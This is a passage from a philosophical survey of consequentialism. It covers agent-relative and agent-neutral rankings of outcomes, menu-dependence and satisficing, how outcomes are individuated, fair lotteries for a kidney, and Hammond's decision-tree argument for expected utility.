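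Michael Smith and Douglas Portmore answer more directly, by appealing to reasons for desire. In 2003, Smith explained relative goodness this way: the best outcome relative to someone is the one that person has most reason to desire. Portmore avoids the dispute about "good" by ranking outcomes directly by the agent's reasons for desiring them. We understand claims of this kind without first learning a moral theory. In James Dreier's example, it seems fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. This answers the complaint that the ranking is unintelligible, but it also changes the subject from what is good to what each person should want, so we need to know whether consequentialism keeps its original appeal.

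### What was so compelling?

Philippa Foot wrote in 1985 that a simple thought haunts us, that nobody could be right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. This thought is about preference, whereas consequentialism is a theory about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines several ways of turning it into a principle about what we may do. The right-hand columns below summarise what each retains and gives up.

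| It is always permissible to … | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| take the morally best option | nearly universal appeal | any difference from deontology |
| bring about the best outcome | the ordinary meaning of "best", and a real disagreement with deontology | constraints, at least on the usual view of value |
| bring about the outcome that is best relative to you | constraints | a clear meaning for "best" |
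| bring about the outcome you have most reason to prefer | constraints and a clear meaning | the connection with goodness |

Foot herself wanted us to give up the second principle. She thought we have no idea of a "best outcome" except as the one benevolence would favour among those we can justly bring about. If she was right, we can't first identify the best outcome and then ask whether justice should stop us from pursuing it.

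The fourth principle keeps only half of Foot's thought. The argument from preference to the second principle depends on two claims, that people ought to prefer better outcomes to worse ones and that they may bring about whichever outcome they ought to prefer. Dreier's example counts against the first. If your child is more gifted than mine, it may be a better outcome, other things being equal, for yours to survive a shipwreck, yet I ought to prefer that mine does. Portmore can therefore reject the first claim and keep the second. An advantage is that the second claim explains why utilitarianism and egoism can both seem attractive. Unlike the utilitarian, the egoist doesn't say that we may always do what is best overall. Both think we may do what we ought to prefer, but they disagree about what that is.

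I don't think this preserves what most people found compelling. Someone drawn to consequentialism because it seems perverse to make the world worse will still find it perverse that Abe must let two people break their promises. Schroeder offers some linguistic evidence that the original thought was agent-neutral. If we say that everyone may always do what has the best results, we readily infer that there is *one* ordering of results, and that everyone may always do what comes highest in it. An agent-relative theorist has to reject this inference. He can offer a different thought instead, which may well be compelling too.

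Non-consequentialists can accept the fourth principle too, as Sachs's objection implies. Portmore can exclude them by adding his claim that reasons for acting come from reasons for wanting, but Hurley denies that this version is compelling.

### Could everyone want Abe to keep his promise?

Schroeder and his opponents both assume that constraints conflict with a neutral ranking. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, disputes this with the case of a mafia that will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A deontologist thinks you ought not to kill the third, and can say that a bystander who could stop you should do so, even though two people would then die. Everyone would have the same aim, that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. This also answers the complaint that a deontologist cares only about keeping her own hands clean, since people who would not be doing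 the killing would oppose it too.

Kieran Setiya reached a similar view in *Must Consequentialists Kill?*. As Richard Chappell reports in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Setiya thinks that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you generally should not want anybody else to do it either. According to Chappell's *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), Setiya defines consequentialism as the combination of two claims:

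- You should perform one of the available acts whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest.
- We can specify which consequences you should prefer without any indexical reference to you.

Since everyone should prefer that you not kill, a consequentialist in this sense can forbid you to kill. Chappell finds the argument about preferences convincing, but thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak.

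Dougherty supplies a ranking to go with the shared aim. He supposes that, other things being equal, one killing that prevents two others is worse than those two killings. To apply this to promises, we could subtract 1 point for an ordinary broken promise and 3 for one broken to prevent others from breaking theirs. The outcome in which Abe breaks his promise then scores −3, and the outcome in which he keeps it scores −2. These scores are the same for everyone, and if Bert were in Abe's position, the outcome in which he kept his promise would also score higher. The earlier proof that no neutral penalties could give this result assumed that Abe's broken promise gets the same penalty whether or not it prevents others. Dougherty doesn't believe his ranking is correct, but he doesn't think it is "off the wall" either.

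One problem is that the ranking leaves very little room for the value of saving people. Suppose five killings score −5 and six score −6. If everyone should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents them, the single killing must score below −5. Now suppose someone kills one person to save five, but the five are killed anyway. This seems no worse than six ordinary killings, so it scores at least −6. Success therefore scores less than 1 point better than failure, although it saves five lives. We could score success below −6, but then, once the killer has acted, we should hope that he fails to save the five.

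A deontologist could respond that only the agent should prefer the five killings, while bystanders should hope that he acts wrongly. Preferences would then differ from person to person again. Chappell argues against this response in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). The title is somewhat misleading about his sympathies, since he argues about what constraints would have to be like and thinks that such constraints make killing seem trivial.

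Hammerton objects that Dougherty's shared aim is ambiguous. Dougherty says that each agent should *ensure* that no one kills to prevent more killings. Nobody can guarantee this, so perhaps we should promote it by making such killings as rare as possible. But suppose that Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent further killings, and that you can stop them only by committing a killing of the same kind yourself, which would horrify them so much that they would abandon their plans. If the aim is to minimise these killings, you should go ahead, so there is no longer a constraint against killing. We could say instead that you must honour the aim in your own conduct. This forbids you to kill, but it makes the rule agent-relative because it gives you a special concern with what *you* do.

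This is a strong objection to Dougherty's rule. It is less decisive against his ranking, because he allows that a consequentialist may need further claims about value to handle more complicated cases, and one could add a claim about killings that prevent preventive killings. But each addition makes it harder to believe that we are discovering what is good rather than recording what the deontologist forbids. Cox and Hammerton (2021) likewise argue in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* that Setiya's neutral theory fails to capture some features of constraints.

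John Broome gives a different example of a neutral constraint. When a miner is trapped, some people think we should spend every available resource on rescuing him, even if this leaves less money for safety and more miners die later. This rule requires all of us to contribute, so it doesn't give special importance to what any one agent does. But it does to whoever is trapped *now*. It therefore looks like a constraint that depends on time and not on the agent. It doesn't help with Abe, who must keep his own promise even if breaking it would prevent two simultaneous breaches by others.

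In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) argues that consequentialists should insist on a neutral ranking. He describes consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism, which tells everyone to promote the same good. In his view, honouring a value like respect in your own conduct amounts to promoting an agent-relative good, your own delivery of respect. He therefore does not object to consequentialists who care about constraints, provided they try to get people in general to comply with them. Such a consequentialist would tell Abe to break his promise if that would increase compliance overall.

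Pettit also insists on neutrality because it contrasts consequentialism more sharply with rival theories. A philosopher can then reject consequentialism by denying that rightness depends on goodness, by making it depend on a relative good, or by limiting the pursuit of neutral good with a constraint. If we admit relative rankings, a theory that makes rightness depend on a relative good becomes a form of consequentialism. The choice is partly about how to use a word, but it also affects how much we learn from hearing that someone is a consequentialist. On Pettit's usage, we learn that her theory gives everyone the same ultimate aim.

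### Outcomes that only one person can face

Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, keeps a single neutral ranking but lets the outcomes differ between people. He starts with versions of consequentialism that judge acts by the outcomes the agent expects. In his example, Lois Lane needs someone to save the world and has enough battery for one phone call. She can ring Superman or Clark Kent, but doesn't know they are the same man. If only actual effects matter, it makes no difference which number she dials, but if her expectations matter, she should ring Superman. For Lois, "Superman arrives" and "Clark arrives" are different outcomes with different values, although they describe the same event.

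Howard applies this to thoughts about oneself. Philosophers call a thought *de se* if the thinker thinks of himself as "I", and not just as someone who happens to be him. For example, you could see a woman in a mirror and think that she deserves a prize more than you do, without realising that she is you. Howard assumes that de se thoughts are private, in the sense that only Abe can think of Abe as "I". So the outcome "I break my promise", as Abe thinks of it, is an outcome for Abe alone, and Bert can consider only the outcome "Abe breaks his promise".

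These private outcomes allow a neutral ranking with three levels. From best to worst, they are:

1. One other person breaks a promise.
2. Two other people break promises.
3. I break a promise.

Abe has to choose between the third level and the second, so he must keep his promise, and so must Bert and Carl in his position. A bystander compares the first level with the second, so she should prefer that Abe break his. Her preference differs from the one Dougherty and Setiya recommend. Abe's *private* outcome isn't among anybody else's outcomes, so nobody is ever in a position to break his own promise to prevent it. This is how Howard avoids the usual contradiction.

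The obvious objection is that "I break my promise" and "Abe breaks his promise" describe exactly the same event, so one can't be worse than the other. Howard answers that on his view we rank representations of events, not the events themselves. Two representations of one broken promise can differ in value, just as two paintings of one landscape can differ in beauty. This makes the proposal coherent, but the comparison with Lois gives it limited support. Lois should ring Superman because, if her beliefs are right, doing so gives her a better chance of being rescued. Abe isn't missing any information about his promise, and thinking of it as his own doesn't change what he expects to happen to anybody.

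Howard admits that such values are odd, but replies that constraints themselves are odd in the same way. A deontologist who tells Abe to care especially about his own promises also gives moral importance to the difference between "I" and "he". This reply seems fair. Howard also admits that a public official can't add up these private values, since from her position every outcome is about somebody else.

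Howard's theory and Sen's are formally similar. We get the same verdicts whether we let each person rank the same outcomes differently or let everyone use the same ranking for different outcomes. Howard prefers the second approach because it keeps the ordinary meaning of "better". He accuses Brown of missing this possibility by using centred worlds, which make it hard to see that the outcomes are private.

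But Howard's ranking isn't unique in Brown's sense either. We could rank Abe's private outcome slightly above or below Bert's without changing any verdict, because nobody ever chooses between them. This isn't a problem for Howard if we can understand "better" without relying on verdicts about right and wrong. Brown needed uniqueness because he let the verdicts alone determine what the good is. Howard instead has to persuade us that a broken promise really is worse when the person thinking about it thinks of the promise-breaker as "I".

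## How much may be counted as part of an outcome?

In an example Amartya Sen published in 1993, a host offers you a plate with a large, a medium and a small slice of cake. It is bad manners to take the largest slice on the plate, so you may take the medium or the small one. If the plate holds only the medium and small slices, the medium one is the largest, and you must take the small one. Whether you may take the medium slice depends on whether the large one is there, even though you may not take the large one anyway. This is *menu-dependence*, which means that a theory's verdict between two options changes with what else is available.

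Dietrich and List explain why no ranking of the three slices fits these verdicts. The medium slice must rank at least as high as the small one, because taking it from the full plate is right, but it must also rank lower, because taking it from the smaller plate is wrong. Allowing gaps or cycles elsewhere in the ranking would not remove the conflict, which involves only these two slices.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples. An acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay away. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would rather stay away. The pattern looks the same as with the cake, but here she learns something from the menu. Presumably her host keeps cocaine in the house whether or not he offers her any, so the offer changes only what she knows about the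 outcome of going to tea. The economist Walter Bossert treats the first invitation as a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a house with cocaine and tea in a house without it. Her choices then fit a single ranking. The cake is a harder case, because the large slice gives you no information about the medium one.

### Good enough

Some theories are menu-dependent because they don't require people to choose the best option. *Satisficing* theories permit an option if its outcome is good enough, even when a better option is available. Brown makes up a simple version, in which an option is right if and only if its total wellbeing is at least 0.8 times the total in every alternative. He applies it to two menus that have two worlds in common.

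| World | Total wellbeing | First menu (at least 96 needed) | Second menu (at least 80 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | right | right |
| w₂ | 80 | wrong | right |
| w₃ | 120 | right | unavailable |
| w₄ | 60 | unavailable | wrong |

A complete ranking must put w₁ strictly above w₂ to match the theory's verdicts on the first menu, but must rank them equally to match its verdicts on the second. The theory therefore violates dominance, because w₁ is right and w₂ is wrong on the first menu, yet w₂ is right on the second, which also includes w₁.

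The two examples violate different halves of that condition. In the cake case, an option stops being right when we take another option away, which Sen's contraction condition rules out. Satisficing never has this effect, because removing options never raises the threshold for being right. Satisficing violates the expansion condition instead. If w₁ and w₂ are the only options, both are right, but adding w₃ makes only one of them wrong. The cake rule satisfies expansion, because two slices smaller than the largest will still be smaller than the largest if the host adds more.

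This difference matters if we allow gaps in the ranking. Suppose one world ranks above another only when 0.8 times its total exceeds the other's total, and all other pairs are unranked. Then w₃ ranks above w₂, but w₁ does not. If we permit every option that nothing outranks, we get exactly the satisficer's verdicts. No ranking with gaps could reproduce the verdicts about the cake, because if nothing on a menu outranks an option, nothing will outrank it after other options are removed.

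The gaps are hard to believe as claims about value, though. A satisficer is sure that 100 units of wellbeing are better than 80, but thinks people may sometimes settle for 80. Gaps are more natural in another theory Brown constructs, for someone who thinks comparing one person's wellbeing with another's is meaningless. On this *Paretian utilitarianism*, an option is wrong if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, and otherwise it is right. Suppose three options give two people (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The third is wrong, because the first is better for one person and no worse for the other, while the second is right. If the first becomes unavailable, the second and third are both right. This theory is menu-dependent too, but its gap represents something its defender believes, that (0, 1) and (1, 0) cannot be compared.

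We would normally say that a satisficer and a utilitarian agree about what is good and disagree about how much of it people must produce. But Brown defines "the good" as the thing that ought to be maximised, which implies that the satisficer believes there is no such thing as the good. Brown replies that satisficers must mean something else by the word. This is surely correct, but if we use the word their way, they do have a ranking of outcomes. They reject the claim that we must always choose from the top of it.

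### Writing the menu into the outcome

An obvious reply to Sen is that we have described the options in too little detail. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, points out that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. A realistic model of their preferences therefore needs more detailed descriptions of the options. In the cake case, we can add that taking the medium slice from the full plate leaves a larger one for somebody else, whereas taking it from the smaller plate doesn't. Even a consequentialist who counts only the effects of an act could care about this difference.

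We could also mention the menu in the descriptions of the outcomes. The possible outcomes would then be "you take the largest slice on offer" and "you take a slice that is not the largest", with the second ranked above the first. All the polite verdicts follow from this ranking. If there is only one slice, you may take it, because nothing on that menu ranks higher.

Satisficing needs this more direct method. The people in w₂ live the same lives whether or not the agent could have produced w₃. To count the two cases as different outcomes, we have to include the availability of w₃ in the outcome, so that one of them is "80 units when 120 were possible".

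If we may include that much, we may be tempted to include the whole menu. Dietrich and List show what happens when we do.

1. Replace each option *x* with a pair, consisting of *x* and the situation in which someone chooses it. "The medium slice from the full plate" and "the medium slice from the smaller plate" become separate outcomes.
2. Give each pair the value 1 if the theory permits that option in that situation, and 0 if it doesn't.
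3. Rank the pairs by these values.

The ranking is complete and transitive, and an agent who maximises it does exactly what the theory permits. This requires only that the theory permit at least one option on each menu. With three slices, there are seven possible menus and 12 pairs of a slice and a menu that contains it. Of the 189 rightness functions that avoid dilemmas, only 13 fit a ranking of the slices themselves, but all 189 fit some ranking of the pairs.

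Fitting every theory this way has a serious drawback: we can't decide where to place a pair until we know whether the choice is right, so the ranking only lists verdicts we already have. If the host brings out a plate we haven't considered, we can't use the list to decide what to take.

Brown has another objection, which resembles his objection to ranking worlds together with agents. Nobody chooses between pairs from different menus, so we can move all the pairs from one menu up or down together without changing any verdict. A theory that maximises one such ranking therefore also maximises many others, and if consequentialism requires exactly one ranking, no theory is consequentialist. For agents, we could repair the definition by requiring exactly one ranking per agent. The same repair fails for menus, because a theory determines only which options on each menu are permissible. If just one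 of three slices is permissible, the order of the other two is undetermined.

Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions of this kind satisfy the contraction condition only vacuously. The condition compares a menu with a smaller one contained in it. If the description of every outcome includes the menu it belongs to, no menu contains another, so the condition never applies. They would prefer a redescription under which the condition applies and the agent satisfies it.

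One of the redescriptions they mention seems to do this, although they group it with the others. In their version of the example, the guest always takes the second-largest slice. If we describe slices by their position, the smaller plate offers the largest and the second-largest, and the full plate also offers the smallest. Everything on the smaller plate is then also on the full one, so the contraction condition applies. The guest satisfies it by taking the second-largest slice both times. She would violate it if she took the second-largest from the full plate and the largest from the smaller one.

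So a theory's ranking can depend on the menu and still exclude a great deal. If the only distinction that may affect the ranking is whether a slice is the largest on offer, there are three possible rankings: largest first, largest last, or a tie. Three of the 189 rightness functions fit, fewer than the 13 that fit a ranking of slices. The theory becomes empty when *every* difference between menus may affect the ranking.

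This creates a problem for consequentialists who take outcomes to be entire possible worlds. A complete description of a world presumably includes what the agent could have done. If so, a world in which you take the medium slice when a larger one was available differs from one in which no larger slice was available. The same world would then never appear on two menus, and dominance would never apply. To avoid this, a consequentialist must either leave some facts out of outcomes or say that some differences between outcomes don't affect their value.

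### Differences that could justify a preference

John Broome's example of Maurice illustrates the same problem for theories of rational preference. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the resulting ranking:

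1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering

The circle disappears because staying at home now counts as two outcomes. But anyone with circular preferences, including Dana on her three Saturdays, could make a similar claim. If we always accept such claims, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Mamou calls this Broome's "emptiness problem".

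Broome proposes two ways to avoid it. The first separates two outcomes exactly when the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. If fear of looking cowardly is a good enough reason, Maurice has four outcomes and his preferences are consistent; otherwise he has three and his preferences are irrational. The second lets Maurice draw whatever distinctions he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about them could justify a preference. Decision theorists face a similar question about the Allais choices, where some people treat winning nothing with regret as a different outcome from winning nothing without it. Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility there and put the restrictions on the utility function.

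Either of Broome's methods would help a consequentialist. It seems reasonable to prefer that a larger slice be left for somebody else, so that difference can count as part of the outcome. The day of the week can't, because it doesn't seem reasonable to prefer taking the largest slice on a Tuesday to taking it on a Wednesday.

Satisficing does less well. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer 80 units when 100 were possible to the same 80 units when 120 were possible. Perhaps the agent wrongs people by denying them 120, but that is a judgement about the act, and the ranking was supposed to explain such judgements. The preference also oddly implies that, if the agent will settle for 80 anyway, someone could improve the outcome by destroying the option of 120 before the agent chooses. A satisficer who only wanted morality to be less demanding has no reason to welcome this implication.

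Broome deliberately brings evaluative judgement into the description of outcomes. His target is the moderate Humean position, which he discusses in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Humeans, named after David Hume, believe that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's finger. Extreme Humeans believe only this, while moderate Humeans add that some *patterns* of preference are irrational, such as Maurice's circle. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If people may draw any distinctions they like and prefer anything to anything, no pattern of choices is irrational. To rule out some patterns, Humeans would have to say that certain preferences could not be justified, which they do not accept.

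Similarly, if Broome is right, consequentialism in ethics can't get its content from its structure alone. That structure requires us to maximise a ranking but leaves the ranking open, and it excludes nothing until we add some claims about which differences between outcomes could matter.

Those claims need not make consequentialism circular, since it has always needed a theory of the good, and a judgement about which outcomes are worth preferring can be part of one. A problem arises if our only reason to separate two outcomes is that an act is right in one case and wrong in the other. A guest might want someone else to have the largest slice of cake, and we can understand that wish without knowing any rules about cake. But if he doesn't care who gets it and thinks only that taking the largest slice is rude, the rule explains his ranking of the outcomes.

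Baccelli and Mongin complain that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's principle. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with the rest of what the person wants. This makes it too easy to separate outcomes, since someone could simply have a strong desire not to take large slices on Wednesdays. In a thick sense, the desire must also be justified itself. For the cake, we might then have to decide whether such politeness is appropriate at this table, and even what justifies politeness as an institution. They think decision theory should mostly use the thin sense. A moral theory can hardly do the same, because it has to include an account of what is worth wanting.

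James Dreier thinks Broome's principle is too restrictive for rationality. He suggests asking Maurice what he cares about, and in particular whether he would prefer staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, but he can still have a view about it. If he says yes, and he cares about how staying at home relates to the alternative, his preferences are consistent. If he had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it and didn't care, those preferences are irrational.

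Mamou answers with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She needs to count visiting Rome as two different outcomes, but can count staying at home as one. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she might well answer no to Dreier's question. We can't tell from the choices alone which outcomes to divide, and asking about one imaginary choice may not be enough.

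Dreier's test would be even less suitable for ethics, because whether you may take the largest slice doesn't depend on whether you care about manners.

### Properties of options and properties of contexts

Dietrich and List try to represent moral theories without redescribing the options. They keep each option fixed and put everything else in the *context*, which includes the menu, the agent and any other relevant circumstances. They then distinguish three kinds of property. An *option property*, such as being vegetarian, depends only on the option. A *context property*, such as there being at least two meals to choose from, depends only on the context. A *relational property*, such as being the most calorific meal on the menu, depends on both.

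In their framework, a moral theory has a *reasons structure*, which consists of

- a function N that gives, for each context K, the set N(K) of properties that matter there, and
- a weighing relation ⊵ between sets of properties, where S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it.

Let N(x, K) be the set of properties that option *x* has in context K and that also matter there. The permissible options are those whose relevant properties outweigh, or tie with, the relevant properties of every available option:

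R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}.

A theory is consequentialist, in their sense, if only option properties ever matter. The next table applies this test to four theories, assuming that an option in the first three rows is a distribution of wellbeing among people.

| Theory | What matters | How it matters | Consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | the total wellbeing | a higher total outweighs a lower one | yes |
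| Entitlement satisfaction | for each person, whether they get what they are entitled to | more satisfied entitlements outweigh fewer | no |
| Satisficing | whether the total is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative | having this property outweighs lacking it | no |
| Politeness | whether the slice is the largest on offer | lacking this property outweighs having it | no |

To see why the second theory fails the test, suppose we can give two people either (5, 5) or (8, 2). If each is entitled to 5, the first distribution satisfies both entitlements and the second satisfies only one, so we must choose the first. But if hard work has entitled one person to 8 and the other to only 2, we must choose the second. The distributions are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context.

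But a consequentialist could say that the hard work is part of the outcome. In the broad sense, an outcome includes the past, so "a hard worker gets less than she earned" would be an option property and the theory would pass. Dietrich and List anticipate such doubts and say that an option should include everything that belongs to the consequences of choosing it, and the context only the situation of choice. This is sensible, but we can't follow it until we have decided what belongs to the consequences. Their framework makes it easier to see where people disagree about consequentialism, but it doesn't settle who is right.

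It also allows intermediate positions. Dreier and Portmore count a theory as consequentialist even if it treats some acts as worse because of who does them. Dietrich and List could accommodate such theories by also admitting properties that depend on the agent, such as "the chooser breaks a promise". Abe's constraint would then be consequentialist, but satisficing and politeness would not, because their relevant properties depend on the menu. Dietrich and List warn that if we admit more and more kinds of context-dependent property, any theory with a reasons structure may count as consequentialist.

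Dietrich and List's own definition has a loophole, because different properties may matter in different contexts. Suppose the slices weigh 150, 100 and 50 grams. Under one possible theory, the only property that matters is weighing 150 grams on the full plate and weighing 100 grams on the smaller plate. If that property counts against a slice, the theory forbids the largest slice on both plates. Yet weight is an option property, so the theory satisfies the definition. Dietrich and List exclude such gerrymandered theories by assumption. A stricter definition would also require the same properties to matter in every context. Each option would then have the same relevant properties on every menu, so the theory's verdicts would have to fit a single relation between options, and the verdicts against taking the largest slice don't.

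The framework must also restrict which properties are admissible. If "being the medium slice on the full plate" is admissible, we can find a reasons structure for any set of verdicts, by the same move that made redescription trivial. Dietrich and List therefore say that we must first decide which properties are serious candidates, perhaps because they are natural or simple. Schwarz finds that they give no informative account of what makes a property count. In his example, someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, but the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model that mentioned only the colour of the cup would predict the same choice. If the properties that count are the person's reasons, we need to know what those reasons are before we can use the model. Similarly, for a moral theory, we need to know what its defenders think makes acts right.

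Brown's definition of consequentialism includes transitivity, while Dietrich and List treat it as a separate question. Their test for consequentialism concerns *which* properties matter, and transitivity concerns *how* they matter. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter, but that "better than" can be cyclic, still appeals only to outcomes. Dietrich and List call a theory *teleological* if its weighing relation is transitive and every set of properties ties with itself. They give an abstract example in which *y* is wrong whenever *x* is available and everything else is always right. Here *x* outweighs *y*, even though a third option, *z*, ties with both. If only option properties matter, this theory is consequentialist but not teleological.

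The reverse is also possible. In an example that Dietrich and List adapt from Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve, we can do one of three things:

- cure one young person of a terminal illness, for a total benefit of 5,000
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, for a total benefit of 10,000
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment, for a total benefit of 15,000

Many people would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, because the totals are higher. But they would choose the first over the third, since it seems disrespectful to let someone die so that others can avoid something so minor. These choices form a circle. Dietrich and List represent them with a relational property, disrespect, which the third option has only when curing the dying person is also possible. Any option without this property outweighs any option with it, and otherwise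 higher totals outweigh lower ones. This weighing relation is transitive, so the theory is teleological. It isn't consequentialist in their sense, because whether an option is disrespectful depends on which other options are available. If all three options are available, the theory requires saving the 10,000.

Temkin takes such cases as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. So we can understand the circle either by keeping a fixed set of outcomes and giving up transitivity, or by keeping transitivity and counting a relation between the options as part of an outcome. The second approach has the advantage of guiding our choice when all three options are available, but a consequentialist who takes it has to explain why disrespect is a feature of the outcome.

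### A fair chance of a kidney

Ann and Bob both need a kidney, and a doctor has only one. Their needs are equal, and they would benefit equally. Most people think the doctor should toss a coin, or at least that this would be better than giving the kidney to Ann without one. If all that matters is who ends up with the kidney, a consequentialist can't explain why. Say that the outcome is worth 10 whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann is worth 10, and tossing a coin is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, which is also 10.

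According to Broome, lotteries are fair because fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Ann and Bob have equal claims to the kidney, and though the doctor can't divide it, she can give them equal chances of getting it. Broome also says that fairness is not a matter of maximising anything. A consequentialist can accept this and still rank a fair outcome above an unfair one. By Broome's principle, "Ann gets the kidney after a fair lottery" and "Ann gets the kidney without a lottery" count as different outcomes if the unfairness could justify a preference between them.

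Adding the coin toss to the description of the outcome isn't enough to distinguish a fair lottery from an unfair one. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin but has already decided to give Ann the kidney however it lands, and it lands heads. The same visible events would have occurred in a fair lottery that landed heads. The difference is that in the fair lottery, Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

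*Modal consequentialism*, which H. Orri Stefánsson defended in 2015, holds that the value of what actually happens can depend on what could have happened instead. For example, we might add 1 point to an outcome's value if the other patient would have got the kidney had the coin landed the other way.

| Doctor's plan | Value if heads | Value if tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann in any case | 10 | 10 | 10 |
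| Toss a coin and follow the result | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The doctor should now toss the coin and follow the result. This ranking also applies to cases we haven't considered, so it is more than a list of verdicts. If the delay caused by a lottery would reduce the winner's wellbeing by 2 units, the lottery would be worth only 9, and the doctor should give the kidney to one of the patients immediately. Someone who thinks a fair chance is worth more can argue for a larger bonus, but the same bonus will then apply to other lotteries of the same kind.

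Modal consequentialism doesn't by itself determine which possibilities matter. Bob's chance of getting the kidney is a fact about what could have happened, but so is the fact that an agent who settled for 80 units of wellbeing could have produced 120. To count the first as part of the outcome and exclude the second, we need a reason that doesn't rely on the doctor having a duty to be fair to Bob. We can look for one by imagining that nobody makes the decision. Suppose a machine that no one can alter assigns the kidney, and always favours people whose names come first in the alphabet. If we would still prefer a machine that gave Bob a chance, then a fair chance seems to be part of what makes an outcome good. If we object only when a doctor chooses, our concern is probably with how she treats her patients, which a deontologist can explain without ranking outcomes.

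## What does consistency require under risk and over time?

Suppose the doctor tosses a coin for the kidney and it lands heads. She can now give Ann the kidney or toss again. If tossing was better than giving Ann the kidney without a toss, it might seem that she should toss again, and go on tossing forever. Almost everybody would tell her to stop after the first toss. If they are right, what she should do depends on what has already happened as well as on what can still happen.

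Decision theorists draw such problems as *decision trees*. At a decision node the agent chooses a branch, at a chance node each branch has a known probability, and every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A *prospect* assigns a probability to each outcome. When decision theorists write about "consequentialism", they usually mean that an agent's behaviour should depend only on which prospects she can bring about, not on the shape of the tree. We can call this the *tree principle*. It differs from consequentialism in ethics because it doesn't say which outcomes are good, or that good outcomes make acts right. But someone who thinks only outcomes matter may find it hard to explain why she should care about the shape of a tree.

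### From trees to expected utility

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used the tree principle to derive much of the standard theory of rational choice. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, applies the argument to ethics. He starts with a *behaviour norm*, which specifies the permissible moves at every decision node and always permits at least one. He then imposes three conditions:

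- *Unrestricted domain*: the norm covers every finite tree that we could construct from the outcomes.
- *Consistency in subtrees*: the norm permits the same moves at a node whether we treat the node as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one.
- *The tree principle*: if two trees make the same prospects attainable, permissible behaviour leads to the same prospects in both.

Hammond calls the second condition "almost tautological", since an agent who has reached a node faces only the part of the tree that follows it.

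Dana's three Saturdays show how these conditions produce a ranking. Suppose her norm requires *x* (driving Luis) over *y* (paying for his taxi), *y* over *z* (leaving him stranded), and *z* over *x*. Suppose also that she has all three options but chooses in two stages.

1. In one tree, she first decides whether to take *z*, and if she doesn't, she chooses between *x* and *y*. By consistency she would then take *x*, so she never ends up with *y*.
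2. In another, she first decides whether to take *x*, and otherwise chooses between *y* and *z*. She never ends up with *z*.
3. In a third, she first decides whether to take *y*, and otherwise chooses between *x* and *z*. She never ends up with *x*.
4. All three trees make the same outcomes attainable, so her norm must lead to the same outcomes in each. But between them the trees exclude every outcome, and a norm always has to permit something.

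A similar construction gives us dominance, the condition from Brown's theorem that if *x* is right and *y* wrong on one menu, *y* is wrong on every menu that includes *x*. Suppose *x* is right and *y* is wrong on some menu. We can build a tree with the same menu in which the agent can reach *x* and *y* only through a later choice between the two. Since *x* is a permissible result, the norm must permit her to move to the later node and to take *x* there. If it also permitted *y* there, *y* would be a permissible result too. So *y* is wrong when *x* and *y* are the only options. The same reasoning shows that *y* can't be right on any other menu that includes *x*. We already know that dominance and the absence of dilemmas give each agent a complete and transitive ranking, in this case of prospects.

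The other main result is the *independence axiom*. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be prospects, and let α be a probability above 0. Consider a tree that leads with probability α to a choice between *p* and *q*, and otherwise to *r*. By consistency, the agent chooses between *p* and *q* as if *r* had never been possible. By the tree principle, she must make the matching choice if she has to settle everything at the start. Therefore

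αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r if and only if p ≽ q.

In other words, mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.

The probability α must be above 0 because the agent's choice at a node she is certain not to reach makes no difference to her overall prospect. This is awkward in game theory, where we need to know how people would respond to moves that nobody expects. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond deals with this problem by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

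Besides these three conditions, Hammond needs *continuity* to show that the agent maximises expected utility. Continuity prevents a verdict from changing abruptly as the probabilities approach a limit. We can then assign a utility u(y) to each outcome *y* so that the norm always selects the prospects with the highest sum of p(y)u(y). These utilities represent the norm's verdicts, but they may not measure how good the outcomes are.

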